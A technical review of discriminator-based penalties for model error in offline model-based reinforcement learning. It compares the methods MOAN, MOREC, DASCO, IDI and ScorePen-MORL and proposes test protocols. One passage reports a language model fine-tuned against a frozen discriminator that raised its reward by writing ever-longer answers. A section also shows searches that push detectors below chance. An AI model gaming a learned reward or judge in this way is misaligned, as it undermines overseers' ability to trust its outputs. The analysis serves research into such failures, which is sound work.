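| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

At every step of a rollout, MOREC's filter makes this kind of selection among ten candidate next states, then stops the rollout if the chosen state's dynamics reward is below 0.6. Suppose all ten should score 0.5, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. A random candidate would pass the threshold 16% of the time, but the highest-scoring of the ten would pass 82% of the time. Adding candidates therefore makes the stopping rule less effective when all of them are bad, although it improves the choice when some are good.

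The 82% figure assumes independent errors. But the candidates share a state and action and often lie close together, so their errors are probably similar, and selection cannot amplify an error that all ten share. MOREC also averages up to 40 discriminators, which reduces the noise. Choosing the candidate with one discriminator and applying the threshold with another would be a further safeguard. If the two discriminators' errors were independent, the pass rate would return to 16%. Splitting MOREC's discriminators into two groups would help less, because they are all saved copies from the same training run.

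*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes an accurate discriminator that helped only modestly in selecting answers. Its method, PARED, trains a small discriminator to separate expert answers from a language model's own answers, using eight features such as helpfulness and length. The discriminator's AUC on held-out examples was 0.83 for answers aimed at adults and 0.91 for answers aimed at children. The researchers then used it to pick the best of 16 answers from one model. Excluding ties, the chosen answer beat a random alternative 54% of the time for adults, with a 95% interval that included 50%, and 63% of the time for children.

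Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers were too similar for selection to achieve much. In the table's terms, true quality would have varied little, so noise would have had more influence on the ranking. MOREC's candidates could have the same problem, since separating real next states from a model's predictions is a different task from ranking ten predictions from the same ensemble.

Policy training searches far more options than filtering does, and a frozen discriminator returns the same error every time the policy revisits a transition. Small errors may still do little damage. Suppose MOAN's reversed penalty varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the policy finds the action with the most favorable penalty among 100 equally good ones. It then gains 0.125η of illusory reward per step. With η = 1, that is about 4% of an expert hopper's reward per step.

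A rare large error is more dangerous. If the discriminator wrongly gives the robot's impossible leap an output of 0.5, the leap gets the same penalty as an ordinary step and keeps its full advantage of 9 over walking. One such mistake barely changes the discriminator's average loss, but the policy can exploit it by leaping from any walking state.

A policy cannot exploit mistakes in a penalty that equals the model's true error. In tests by Yu and colleagues, such a penalty did only slightly better than estimated penalties, which suggests that exploitation of the penalty was not the main problem there. But their estimated penalties came from the dynamics ensemble, not from a discriminator.

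### Searching for inputs that a detector misses

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured how far a deliberate search can degrade an accurate detector of out-of-distribution images. They tested 14 detectors that treat CIFAR-10 photographs as normal. The outliers included house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

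Yoon and colleagues searched for the outlier that each detector scored as most normal. One search adjusted an image's rotation, position, scale and shear, and another adjusted its colours. A third searched the outputs of an image generator trained on the outliers. All three searches used only the detector's scores. Yoon and colleagues also tested small changes to individual pixels. The table gives the AUC for five detectors, where 0.5 is chance level.

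| Detector | Ordinary house numbers | Worst pixel changes | Worst geometric change | Worst colour change | Worst generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI (self-supervised features) | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| OE (trained to be unsure about outliers) | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ROWL (extra classes for outliers) | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
| SNGP (network with a Gaussian process) | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
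| MD (distance in a classifier's features) | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

The five detectors score almost the same on ordinary images. Under search, their scores range from nearly unchanged to far below chance. A score below chance means that the detector rates the outliers as more normal than real CIFAR-10 photographs.

None of the 14 is a GAN discriminator, although ROWL resembles one because it gives its negatives their own classes. But the search is quite similar to policy training, since MOAN's policy also learns from the penalty's values and not from the discriminator's gradients. The search doesn't need many dimensions either. The colour search had four adjustable quantities, while a hopper policy sets three joint torques at every step. However, the policy can only reach states that the dynamics model generates, and it is also maximising reward, so it may never encounter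 the discriminator's worst mistakes.

### A model trained to fool its own discriminator

MOAN generates rollouts with the same dynamics model that it trained to make the discriminator classify predictions as real. This training favours any change that raises the discriminator's output, D, whether or not it makes the prediction more accurate.

Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and the discriminator detects 80 of them. Adversarial training then corrects 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The model now makes only 28 kinds of error, but the discriminator detects just 8 of them. Its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 29%, although the discriminator itself hasn't changed, so the penalty now misses most of the kinds of error that remain.

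Training might also remove the feature that reveals an error without correcting the error. For example, a discriminator might recognise bad predictions because the joint angles don't match the joint speeds. The model can raise D by making the two consistent, but it may still predict that the robot will run when it would really fall.

MOAN updates its discriminator after each model update, so the discriminator may detect new errors, but only at recorded state-action pairs.

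MOREC avoids much of this problem because its rollouts come from a separate ensemble that never trains against the discriminator. The discriminator can still miss some of the ensemble's errors, but no training step has favoured them for that reason. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten predictions does favour such errors, though more weakly than training against the discriminator would. The MOREC-MU variant does train its dynamics model to raise the dynamics reward. It did well on the refrigerator task, so this kind of training is not always harmful, at least when a simple rule governs the dynamics.

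Researchers could measure the effect in MOAN by training one model with α = 0 and another with α > 0, giving each its own discriminator, and comparing how well each discriminator detects its model's remaining errors. MOAN's published ablation varied α but measured only the policy's return.

### A frozen discriminator and a changing policy

MOAN trains its discriminator on predictions at recorded state-action pairs, then keeps it frozen while the policy moves away from those pairs. To test the effect of training a policy against a frozen discriminator, Wiliński and colleagues took a language model already trained on expert answers and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning with ln D as the reward. One version kept the discriminator frozen, and the other regularly retrained it on the model's recent answers.

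| Measure | Frozen discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length by the end (expert answers: 532 tokens) | 1,480 tokens | about 648 tokens |
| Discriminator's AUC on held-out prompts | 0.076 | about 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen discriminator had learned to associate longer answers with experts, so the language model could raise its reward by writing more. The model's answers averaged 574 tokens early in training and kept getting longer. The discriminator's AUC was 0.076, meaning it almost always rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' answers. The same failure occurs in the earlier Gaussian example, where the ideal log-odds keep rising as x moves far outside the data.

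Retraining mattered much less when length was not among the features, raising the win rate only from 83.7% to 84.6%. So a frozen discriminator is not always exploitable, but one feature that the policy can push beyond the data is enough to make it so. A language model judged the answers and may have its own preferences about style and length, but the change in length doesn't depend on the judge.

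The AUC reversal could also serve as a warning in offline reinforcement learning, because measuring it requires only recorded transitions and model rollouts. If the discriminator gives higher outputs to rollouts than to held-out real transitions, the policy is probably exploiting a weakness in the discriminator. Exploitation can also occur without a reversal, since a policy can exploit one bad transition without making the discriminator's average output unusual.

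Instead of retraining their discriminator, Beltran-Velez and colleagues keep it frozen and rely on a KL penalty, which penalises their image generator for moving away from its starting point. In the Gaussian example, a generator that maximised the log-odds alone would move left forever. With the correct KL weight, the generator's mean moves from 0.5 to 0, the mean of the real data. With half that weight, it overshoots to −0.5, so the error is as large as it was at the start but in the other direction.

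The frozen discriminator works here because the KL term is measured against the same generator that supplied the discriminator's negative examples. The discriminator's pretrained image features are a second safeguard, because changes that those features don't capture can't raise the reward. MOAN's policy training has neither safeguard. On one image generator, SiT, training with the frozen discriminator reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 9.38 to 2.62. Ratings from separate models of human preference also improved, although the generator never trained on them, which suggests that the gains didn't come only from exploiting the discriminator.

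### Retraining and the conflict it creates

Once the discriminator trains on the policy's behaviour, the policy becomes part of the generator and has to maximise reward while resembling the data. *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that these goals conflict when the dataset contains both good and bad actions. To fool the discriminator completely, the policy would have to repeat the bad actions too. Because it doesn't, the discriminator can still tell the policy's actions from the data, which can make adversarial training unstable.

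For example, suppose the dataset contains a good action and a bad action equally often in some state. If the policy always takes the good action, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 for the good action and 1 for the bad one. The discriminator's signal therefore pushes the policy towards the bad action, even though the dataset fully supports the good one.

Vuong and colleagues propose a remedy, DASCO, which adds a second generator with no reward to maximise. The discriminator compares the dataset with an equal mixture of actions from the policy and the second generator. In the example, the second generator learns to take the bad action, so the mixture matches the dataset and D is 0.5 for both actions. If the policy takes an action that the dataset lacks, the second generator cannot compensate, and D is 0 for that action.

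The mixture can match the data only if the policy takes no action more than twice as often as the dataset does. If the best action makes up 10% of the data in some state, the theoretical solution takes it only 20% of the time. This constraint is looser than copying the data, but it still limits how much the policy can improve.

The second generator raised scores by 9 to 16 points on each of the four datasets in the ablation. DASCO also reduces the weight of the critic's value estimate for actions that the discriminator scores as unlikely. Removing this weighting lowered scores by about 3 points on halfcheetah medium-expert and 4 on hopper medium-expert. On two datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a large maze, scores fell from 64.4 and 74.1 to 0. Without the weighting, ln D in the policy's objective evidently did not stop the policy from exploiting the critic's errors there. For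 the maze results, Vuong and colleagues chose among trained policies by their true performance, which someone with only a dataset could not do.

DASCO has no dynamics model, and its discriminator scores actions instead of predicted transitions. Its experiments therefore support the diagnosis of conflicting goals but do not test a model-error penalty. The same conflict should arise wherever the negatives come from the policy's rollouts. AMPL has this design with a single generator, and its discriminator term hurt performance on halfcheetah medium-replay, which fits the diagnosis. MOAN's first stage avoids the conflict because it does not involve the policy.

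Retraining is not always unstable. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability, but their discriminator had only eight inputs and a simple form, which limited its ability to overpower the policy.

### Real-looking steps in an unreal trajectory

A discriminator that scores one transition at a time can miss errors that accumulate. Suppose a robot's state has 17 dimensions, and the environment adds noise to every dimension at each step. The model adds the same noise plus a constant drift in each dimension, equal to a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. As in the HalfCheetah example, an ideal discriminator can tell a real step from a predicted one only 58% of the time, and the reversed MOAN penalty is 1.02, barely more than a perfect model would get.

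After 100 steps, the drift has grown by a factor of 100 but the spread of the noise by only a factor of 10, so the model's final state is off by one standard deviation in every dimension. A discriminator that compared the first state with the last would be right 98% of the time.

In theory, adding up the log-odds along the rollout solves this. They average about −0.085 per step, so they total about −8.5 after 100 steps. But a trained discriminator's log-odds would have to be very accurate, since a constant error of 0.1 per step would add up to 10 and hide the drift.

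Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, check short stretches of a rollout instead of single transitions. Their method, IDI, works as follows:

1. A network learns to represent windows of several consecutive transitions. It trains only on the dataset and places windows from nearby points in the same trajectory close together.
2. Each rollout starts from a recorded state, with the transitions before it as the initial history.
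3. After each predicted step, IDI measures the average distance from the latest window to its nearest neighbours among the recorded windows. This is the support score, and a high score means poor support.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, IDI discards the new transition and ends the rollout. The threshold comes from the scores that recorded windows get when compared with one another.

Kim and Sreenath kept only 100 of the 1,000 episodes in each of three D4RL medium datasets so that generated data would be useful. On halfcheetah, IDI raised the normalised return from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 that the same algorithm reached with all the data and no rollouts. IDI also did better on all three robots than fixed-length rollouts or rollouts that stopped when ensemble disagreement was high. Accepted rollouts averaged 6.2 steps on halfcheetah, 4.8 on hopper and 3.7 on walker2d.

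They also measured how well different scores tracked the model's accumulated error on halfcheetah. AUROC, also called AUC, here measures how well a score picks out high-error rollouts.

| Score | Correlation with rollout error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| One-step error | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance between windows | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| IDI's support score | 0.94 | 0.91 |

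Over the first ten steps, the error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 while disagreement changed little. Kim and Sreenath did not test a discriminator, but even the true one-step error leaves much of the accumulated error unexplained, so a discriminator that measured one-step error perfectly could still miss a good deal of drift.

The correlation of 0.94 probably overstates the method's accuracy. Kim and Sreenath averaged the scores across rollouts at each step, and both the error and the support score rise as a rollout gets longer, so a simple count of steps might also have correlated strongly with the error. The results come from only one dataset. Like a density estimate, the support score would also make an accurate rollout of a new behaviour look unsupported.

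### Failure with perfect dynamics

Even a perfect measure of model error would miss one failure. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. Every penalty for dynamics uncertainty then becomes zero, so methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. The table compares MOBILE, one of these methods, with RAVL, the alternative Sims and colleagues propose.

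| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues attribute value overestimation to short rollouts. If every rollout starts from a state in the dataset and lasts five steps, some states may be reachable only on the fifth step. The critic uses its value estimates for those states to update the values of earlier states, but the rollout ends before the policy can try any action from them, so the estimates are never corrected. Policy training favours the states with the most overestimated values, and the error spreads to the critic's estimates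 for other states.

A test of this explanation used a two-dimensional environment where training failed in the same way. Supplying the correct values at the unreachable states fixed the problem, although the correction affected only 0.4% of the states in training. On walker2d medium-expert, the critic's values also grew far too large for errors in the model's rewards to explain. RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates, which reduces the value of states where the critics disagree.

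Sims and colleagues did not test a discriminator, but their argument applies to one. If the model is perfect and the state-action pairs match, the discriminator gives every transition the same penalty, so the penalty cannot discourage the policy from seeking out these states.

Existing penalties may work partly by accident. Sims and colleagues found that they correlate with disagreement among critics, probably because both increase with distance from the data. A discriminator whose output also reflects occupancy could give the same protection. DARC and DARA remove the occupancy factor, which makes the signal a purer measure of model error but could remove that protection.

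Stopping rollouts early can also leave some states with uncorrected values. MOREC and IDI both discard a rejected transition and keep the one before it, so the critic must still estimate the value of the last accepted state. If the filter rejects every action the policy tries from that state, the critic never updates that estimate. MOReL and MODA avoid this by ending the episode with a large negative reward, but this penalizes the policy for every false alarm.

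## Testing the signal against real model error

A discriminator's output is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the transitions that get an output of 0.8 are real. It tracks model error if the penalty computed from it is larger where the model's prediction is further from the truth. An output can have either property without the other, and tracking error matters more for a reward penalty. The MOAN and MOREC papers each compare a discriminator-based signal with the model's true error, but neither does so for policies that have learned to exploit the model, which is a harder test. A 2021 study ran that test on ensemble penalties, and discriminator-based penalties should have to pass it too.

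### Calibrated scores and useful scores

Suppose a held-out set contains equal numbers of real and generated transitions, split into four groups of equal size. Score A gives every transition 0.5. Score B gives every transition a high score, but a slightly lower one where predictions are worse.

| Group | Share that is real | Average error of the generated ones | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
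| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since its output is always 0.5 and half of the transitions are real. But a penalty of 1 − A is the same everywhere, so it cannot steer a policy away from transitions with high model error. Score B is badly calibrated, with an output of 0.8 in the last group, where only 10% of transitions are real. Yet 1 − B rises with the error from each group to the next, and the penalty weight λ can correct its scale. DAM's importance weights need calibrated outputs because they use D/(1 − D) directly. In the last group, Score B would give a weight of 4, while the correct weight is 0.11.

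Even a discriminator that is calibrated in every group can rank a small model error above a large one. Suppose that at one state-action pair the true and predicted next states both have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model's mean is off by 0.03. At another pair, both standard deviations are 1 and the mean is off by 0.5. At the model's mean, the ideal D is 0.01 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. The reversed MOAN penalty is therefore 1.41 in the first case and 1.03 in the second, although the second error is about 17 times larger.

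Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one measures error. The total variation distances are 0.87 and 0.20, so the penalty ranks the two cases correctly by the measure in MOPO's main bound. Most experiments instead measure the distance between the predicted and true next states. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* defends that choice for simulated robots, whose dynamics are deterministic. If the model's prediction is also treated as a single point, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted and true states, and MOPO's Wasserstein bound applies under its smoothness assumption. Total variation would be 1 for any error, however small.

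The correlation depends on how error is measured. The same study correlated ensemble penalties with the negative log probability that the model gives to the true next state, which measures error relative to the predicted standard deviation. With this measure, the rank correlation of MOPO's penalty on halfcheetah rose from 0.78 to 0.87, while that of MOReL's penalty, which ignores predicted standard deviations, stayed at 0.79. A discriminator's log-odds also depend on the error relative to the predicted spread, so its correlation would probably rise too, and a fair test should report both measures.

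### MOAN's plot

Yang and colleagues drew random state-action pairs from the hopper medium-replay dataset and plotted each penalty against the model's error there. They rescaled both quantities from 0 to 1, so a perfect penalty would put every point on the diagonal. MOAN's points lay much closer to the diagonal than MOPO's, which were mostly above it. They conclude that MOAN's penalty is more accurate and that MOPO's is too conservative, but they give no correlation coefficient.

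The pairs come from the dataset, which records the true next states, so making this plot doesn't require a simulator. But the plot leaves out behavior like the robot's leap, because the dataset has no examples of it.

The rescaling causes a further problem. It removes the absolute size of the penalty, so a point above the diagonal doesn't show that the penalty is too large for training. The weight λ sets that size anyway. And a point's height depends on whether the two axes use squared quantities. Suppose a predicted standard deviation is exactly proportional to the size of the error, which would make it an ideal penalty by this test. If the horizontal axis shows squared error, as its label says, an error half as large as the maximum sits at 0.25 across and 0.5 up, well above the diagonal. (The printed formula for the axis is an unsquared distance, so the label may be wrong.)

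MOAN's formula uses the variance instead of the standard deviation. Even without a discriminator, that change would move the point in this example down to 0.25, onto the diagonal. Part of MOAN's advantage in the plot could therefore come from squaring. A rank correlation would have settled this, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order.

### MOREC's correlation

Luo and colleagues also tested the dynamics reward on transitions beyond the recorded pairs. On walker2d medium-replay, they trained a policy to imitate the dataset's actions, ran it inside the learned model for 500 trajectories, and compared the dynamics reward at each step with the distance between the predicted and true next states. The Pearson correlation was −0.761, meaning transitions with a higher dynamics reward tended to have smaller errors. Some errors were around 3, compared with a typical error of 0.63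 on validation data, so the discriminators were still informative about predictions much worse than those on the dataset.

They also scored the true next state at each of the same state-action pairs and found that most got high dynamics rewards. This is a valuable control because the two transitions share a state and action, so any difference in score must come from the next state. A discriminator that only recognised unfamiliar actions would have scored both low.

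Results are less uniform across the plots for all twelve D4RL locomotion datasets. On walker2d and hopper, the true next state nearly always scored higher than the model's prediction. On walker2d, however, the gap between the two scores became large only when the error approached 0.3. Errors on hopper reached only about 0.5, so those plots give little evidence of how the signal behaves when the model is badly wrong. On halfcheetah, the true next state reliably scored higher only when the error was below about 1.

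The main gap in the test is that it doesn't cover exploitation. Unlike a policy that imitates the data, a policy trained for reward has an incentive to reach states where the model's errors favour it. Luo and colleagues also report no correlation for the ensemble penalty on the same rollouts, so there is no baseline for the −0.761. That correlation accounts for 58% of the variance in a linear fit, but predicted standard deviations might have done as well.

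### Errors that a policy goes looking for

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes the comparison missing from both papers, but only for ensemble penalties. It tests each penalty in two ways on the hopper and halfcheetah datasets.

In the transfer test, the researchers train a model on one D4RL dataset and measure its errors on datasets that other policies collected with the same robot. For example, a model trained on medium data might have to predict the results of random actions. The datasets record the true next states, so this test needs no simulator.

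The second test looks at errors under exploitation:

1. Train several policies inside the model for 500 iterations, with no penalty, from four random seeds.
2. Compare each policy's predicted return with its real return, and keep the five policies whose returns the model overestimates most.
3. Run these policies in the model, recording every penalty at every step.
4. Load each state and action into the simulator to get the true next state, and compare it with the model's prediction.

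The model can produce states that no real robot could reach. The simulator accepted almost all of them, but the researchers had to clip extreme values to between −10 and 10.

The table lists two correlations between the penalty and squared error, Spearman first, both averaged over datasets and 12 seeds. The Spearman correlation compares only the rankings, so it doesn't depend on the scale or shape of the penalty. The Pearson correlation is high only if the relationship is also close to a straight line.

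| Penalty | Halfcheetah, transfer | Halfcheetah, exploited | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Largest distance between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
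| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The ensemble variance is the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their mean predictions, and the ensemble standard deviation is its square root. The standard deviation therefore combines randomness in the environment with uncertainty from lack of data. It ranked errors slightly better than MOPO's or MOReL's penalty in every column.

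On halfcheetah, the four better penalties all lost about 0.2 of rank correlation when the errors came from exploitative policies. A test on data from other policies would have missed this. Hopper shows no such drop, so exploitation does not always make errors harder to detect. The penalties in the bottom two rows both compare detailed probabilities under different Gaussians, and the researchers blame their failure partly on how sensitive likelihoods are. A discriminator's density ratio could have the same problem.

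MOREC's −0.761 cannot be meaningfully compared with the Pearson figures in this table, none of which exceeds 0.67. The numbers come from different robots, MOREC measures plain distance instead of squared error, and its policy was imitating the data. A meaningful comparison would have to test both signals on the same model and rollouts, using the same error measure.

### Spikes and distance from the data

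Across 30,000 rollouts, the model's median error grew with the number of steps on nearly every dataset. Within a single rollout, however, the error mostly stayed low, jumped at a few steps, and then often came back down. A penalty needs to be large at those few steps, and a correlation over all steps may not show whether it is.

The researchers therefore tested each penalty as a detector of large model errors. For errors above the 90th percentile, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.90 and an average precision of 0.55. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged steps that really have large errors, averaged over possible thresholds. For errors above the 99th percentile, the AUC rose to 0.93 but the average precision fell to 0.25. That is 25 times better than flagging steps at random, but about three in four flagged steps would still be false alarms, which is a serious problem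 for methods that end a rollout at every flagged step.

When the target was instead the distance from each generated state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the dataset, the AUC at the 90th percentile was only 0.79. In one hopper rollout, the model made a large error close to the data and an accurate prediction far from it. The researchers suggest that model-based methods may succeed because they can use accurate predictions outside the data. Testing a discriminator against both targets would show directly whether its output follows the dynamics factor or the occupancy factor.

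A penalty that correlates well with model error doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a search over penalties, weights, rollout lengths and ensemble sizes, the ensemble's standard deviation or variance performed best on nine of twelve datasets, but MOPO's penalty did best on the other three despite its weaker correlations. The penalty's shape also seems to matter, and the weight λ can't change it because λ only rescales the penalty. On hopper, the standard deviation performed well but the variance never did, while on halfcheetah the variance was often the better choice.

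The protocol trains its exploitative policies without a penalty, a gap that matters a great deal for discriminators. These policies learn to exploit model errors in general, whereas a policy trained with a discriminator penalty learns to exploit the model errors that the penalty misses.

### Signals that do not estimate model error

COMBO avoids the problem by not estimating uncertainty, because a neural network's uncertainty estimates are hard to trust where a policy leaves the data. Instead, it trains its critic on recorded and generated transitions and pushes down the value estimates for generated state-action pairs that lie outside the data. On the first version of the D4RL datasets, COMBO's average score was 64.1, compared with 36.7 for MOPO.

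*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes that gap much weaker evidence against uncertainty penalties. In the paper's own runs, MOPO averaged 34.2. Switching to the ensemble standard deviation, with 20-step rollouts, an automatically adjusted weight and the same settings for every dataset, raised this to 49.0, which closes about half the gap to COMBO. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised it to 65.2. So COMBO's lead came largely from MOPO's settings. COMBO's practical argument still holds, though, because the tuning apparently relied on returns in the simulator.

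Another approach looks at the data's density. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are concerned with "cliffs", places where the density of the data changes sharply. Their method, ScorePen-MORL, trains a diffusion model to estimate the score, ∇ log p(s, a), which is the direction in which the log density of the dataset rises fastest. It then subtracts

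β·‖∇ log p(s, a)‖²

from the critic's target for each generated transition, where β is the penalty weight.

For data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score is −x. The penalty is 0 at the centre and 100β at both −10 and 10. Because the signal doesn't depend on the model, it avoids the blind spot at −10 that the ideal discriminator had in the earlier Gaussian example, but it also penalises an accurate prediction at −10 as heavily as a wrong one.

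The theory behind the penalty starts from n, the number of times the dataset contains a state-action pair. With high probability, the model's total variation error at that pair is at most a constant divided by √n. Liu and colleagues then show that the logarithm of this bound is at most the squared score plus a constant. They assume that one small step along the score reaches a well-covered region. This assumption is reasonable near a sharp drop in data density, but it fails in a large region with sparse, even coverage. The score there is zero because the density is flat, so the penalty vanishes even though the model has seen little data.

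Liu and colleagues used a test environment in which an agent moves on a plane, by up to 0.05 in each direction per action. The data are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and the goal is inside it, 0.1 from the edge. They tried eight penalty weights for each of three methods, and only ScorePen-MORL found the best path. Agents trained with MOBILE or Count-MORL, which penalises rarely recorded state-action pairs, left the square when the weight was low and stayed away from both the edge and the goal when it was high. Consistent with this, ScorePen-MORL's penalty map followed the square's outline most closely.

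This is a good demonstration of boundary detection, but it doesn't test the signal against model error, which Liu and colleagues don't report. The same addition rule holds inside and outside the square in this environment, so a model's predictions could be accurate well beyond the edge.

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, ScorePen-MORL averaged 82.0, and MOPO with MOREC's discriminator filter averaged 83.7 in its own paper. Both papers list the same scores for MOPO and MOBILE, which makes the comparison more reliable than most across papers, but each team tuned its own method and the gap is only 1.7 points. Adding ScorePen-MORL to MOBILE gave 81.2, slightly below ScorePen-MORL alone, so combining two signals does not necessarily beat using the better one alone.

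None of these experiments compares a discriminator with the alternatives on equal terms. MOAN's plot includes one alternative, MOPO's standard deviation, on recorded pairs. MOREC reports a correlation for its own signal but not for any alternative. The 2021 study doesn't test a discriminator, and ScorePen-MORL's comparisons include neither a discriminator nor a measure of model error.

### A test sequence for a discriminator penalty

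The easiest check is reliability on held-out data. Whole episodes should be kept out of the training of both the model and the discriminator, since neighbouring steps in one episode are nearly identical. The model predicts the next state at each held-out state-action pair, the real and predicted transitions are grouped by the discriminator's output D, and each group's average D is compared with its share of real transitions. The standard error on that share is about 0.05 for a group of 100 transitions and 0.016 for a group of 1,000, so the larger size is needed to distinguish 0.45, where MOREC stops a rollout, from 0.5.

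A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 passes this check, so a second test should shift the held-out next states by known amounts and measure whether D falls as the shift grows. If D doesn't fall, an output near 0.5 is no evidence that the model is accurate.

The next test, on transfer datasets, is to train on one policy's data and score the model's predictions on another's. The baseline to beat is the ensemble standard deviation, which has rank correlations of 0.82 on halfcheetah and 0.79 on hopper. It should be recomputed from the same model rather than copied from the table. Someone with a single dataset can hold out a type of behaviour, such as every episode in which the robot runs. Luo and colleagues also scored the true next states, which is worth doing because a low D for both the true and the predicted outcome means the discriminator is reacting to an unfamiliar state-action pair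 and would penalise good extrapolation.

The third stage runs policies in the model and replays every step in a simulator, as in the 2021 protocol, but it should include policies trained with the discriminator penalty as well as policies trained without one. It should compute the correlation separately at each rollout step, because a penalty can otherwise score well simply by rising with rollout length, as In-Distribution Imagination's support score may have done. It should also report average precision for spikes, since a high AUC can hide many false alarms.

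The next step is to search for the discriminator's worst mistakes by looking, from recorded states, for actions with a high predicted value and a low penalty, and replaying the best candidates. The search has to include the value of the next state, because the robot's leap earns no more immediate reward than a step of walking. The model's error on these transitions can then be compared with its error on randomly chosen transitions that have equally low penalties. If the penalty is sound, the two should be similar. If the search finds far larger errors, policy training can probably find them too. The number of candidates searched should be reported with the result.

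The last test removes the discriminator term and keeps the dynamics model, the ensemble penalty and the code the same. The MOAN paper lacks this ablation. One control replaces D with a constant. Another useful control shuffles the discriminator's penalties among the generated transitions, which preserves their overall size and spread but breaks their link to particular errors. A shared codebase matters because published methods can differ from their code. According to the 2021 study, the HALT state that defines MOReL does not appear in its released code.

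Each version also needs its own tuning. In the 2021 search, the best penalty weights ranged from 0.21 to 39 and the best rollout lengths from 5 to 47 steps, so a fixed setting could happen to favour either version. Each version also needs enough training runs, because scores vary widely between them. The tuned method's score on hopper medium had a standard deviation of 15 between runs. At that level, a 10-point difference reaches two standard errors only with about 18 runs of each version, and MOAN's scores come from five runs.
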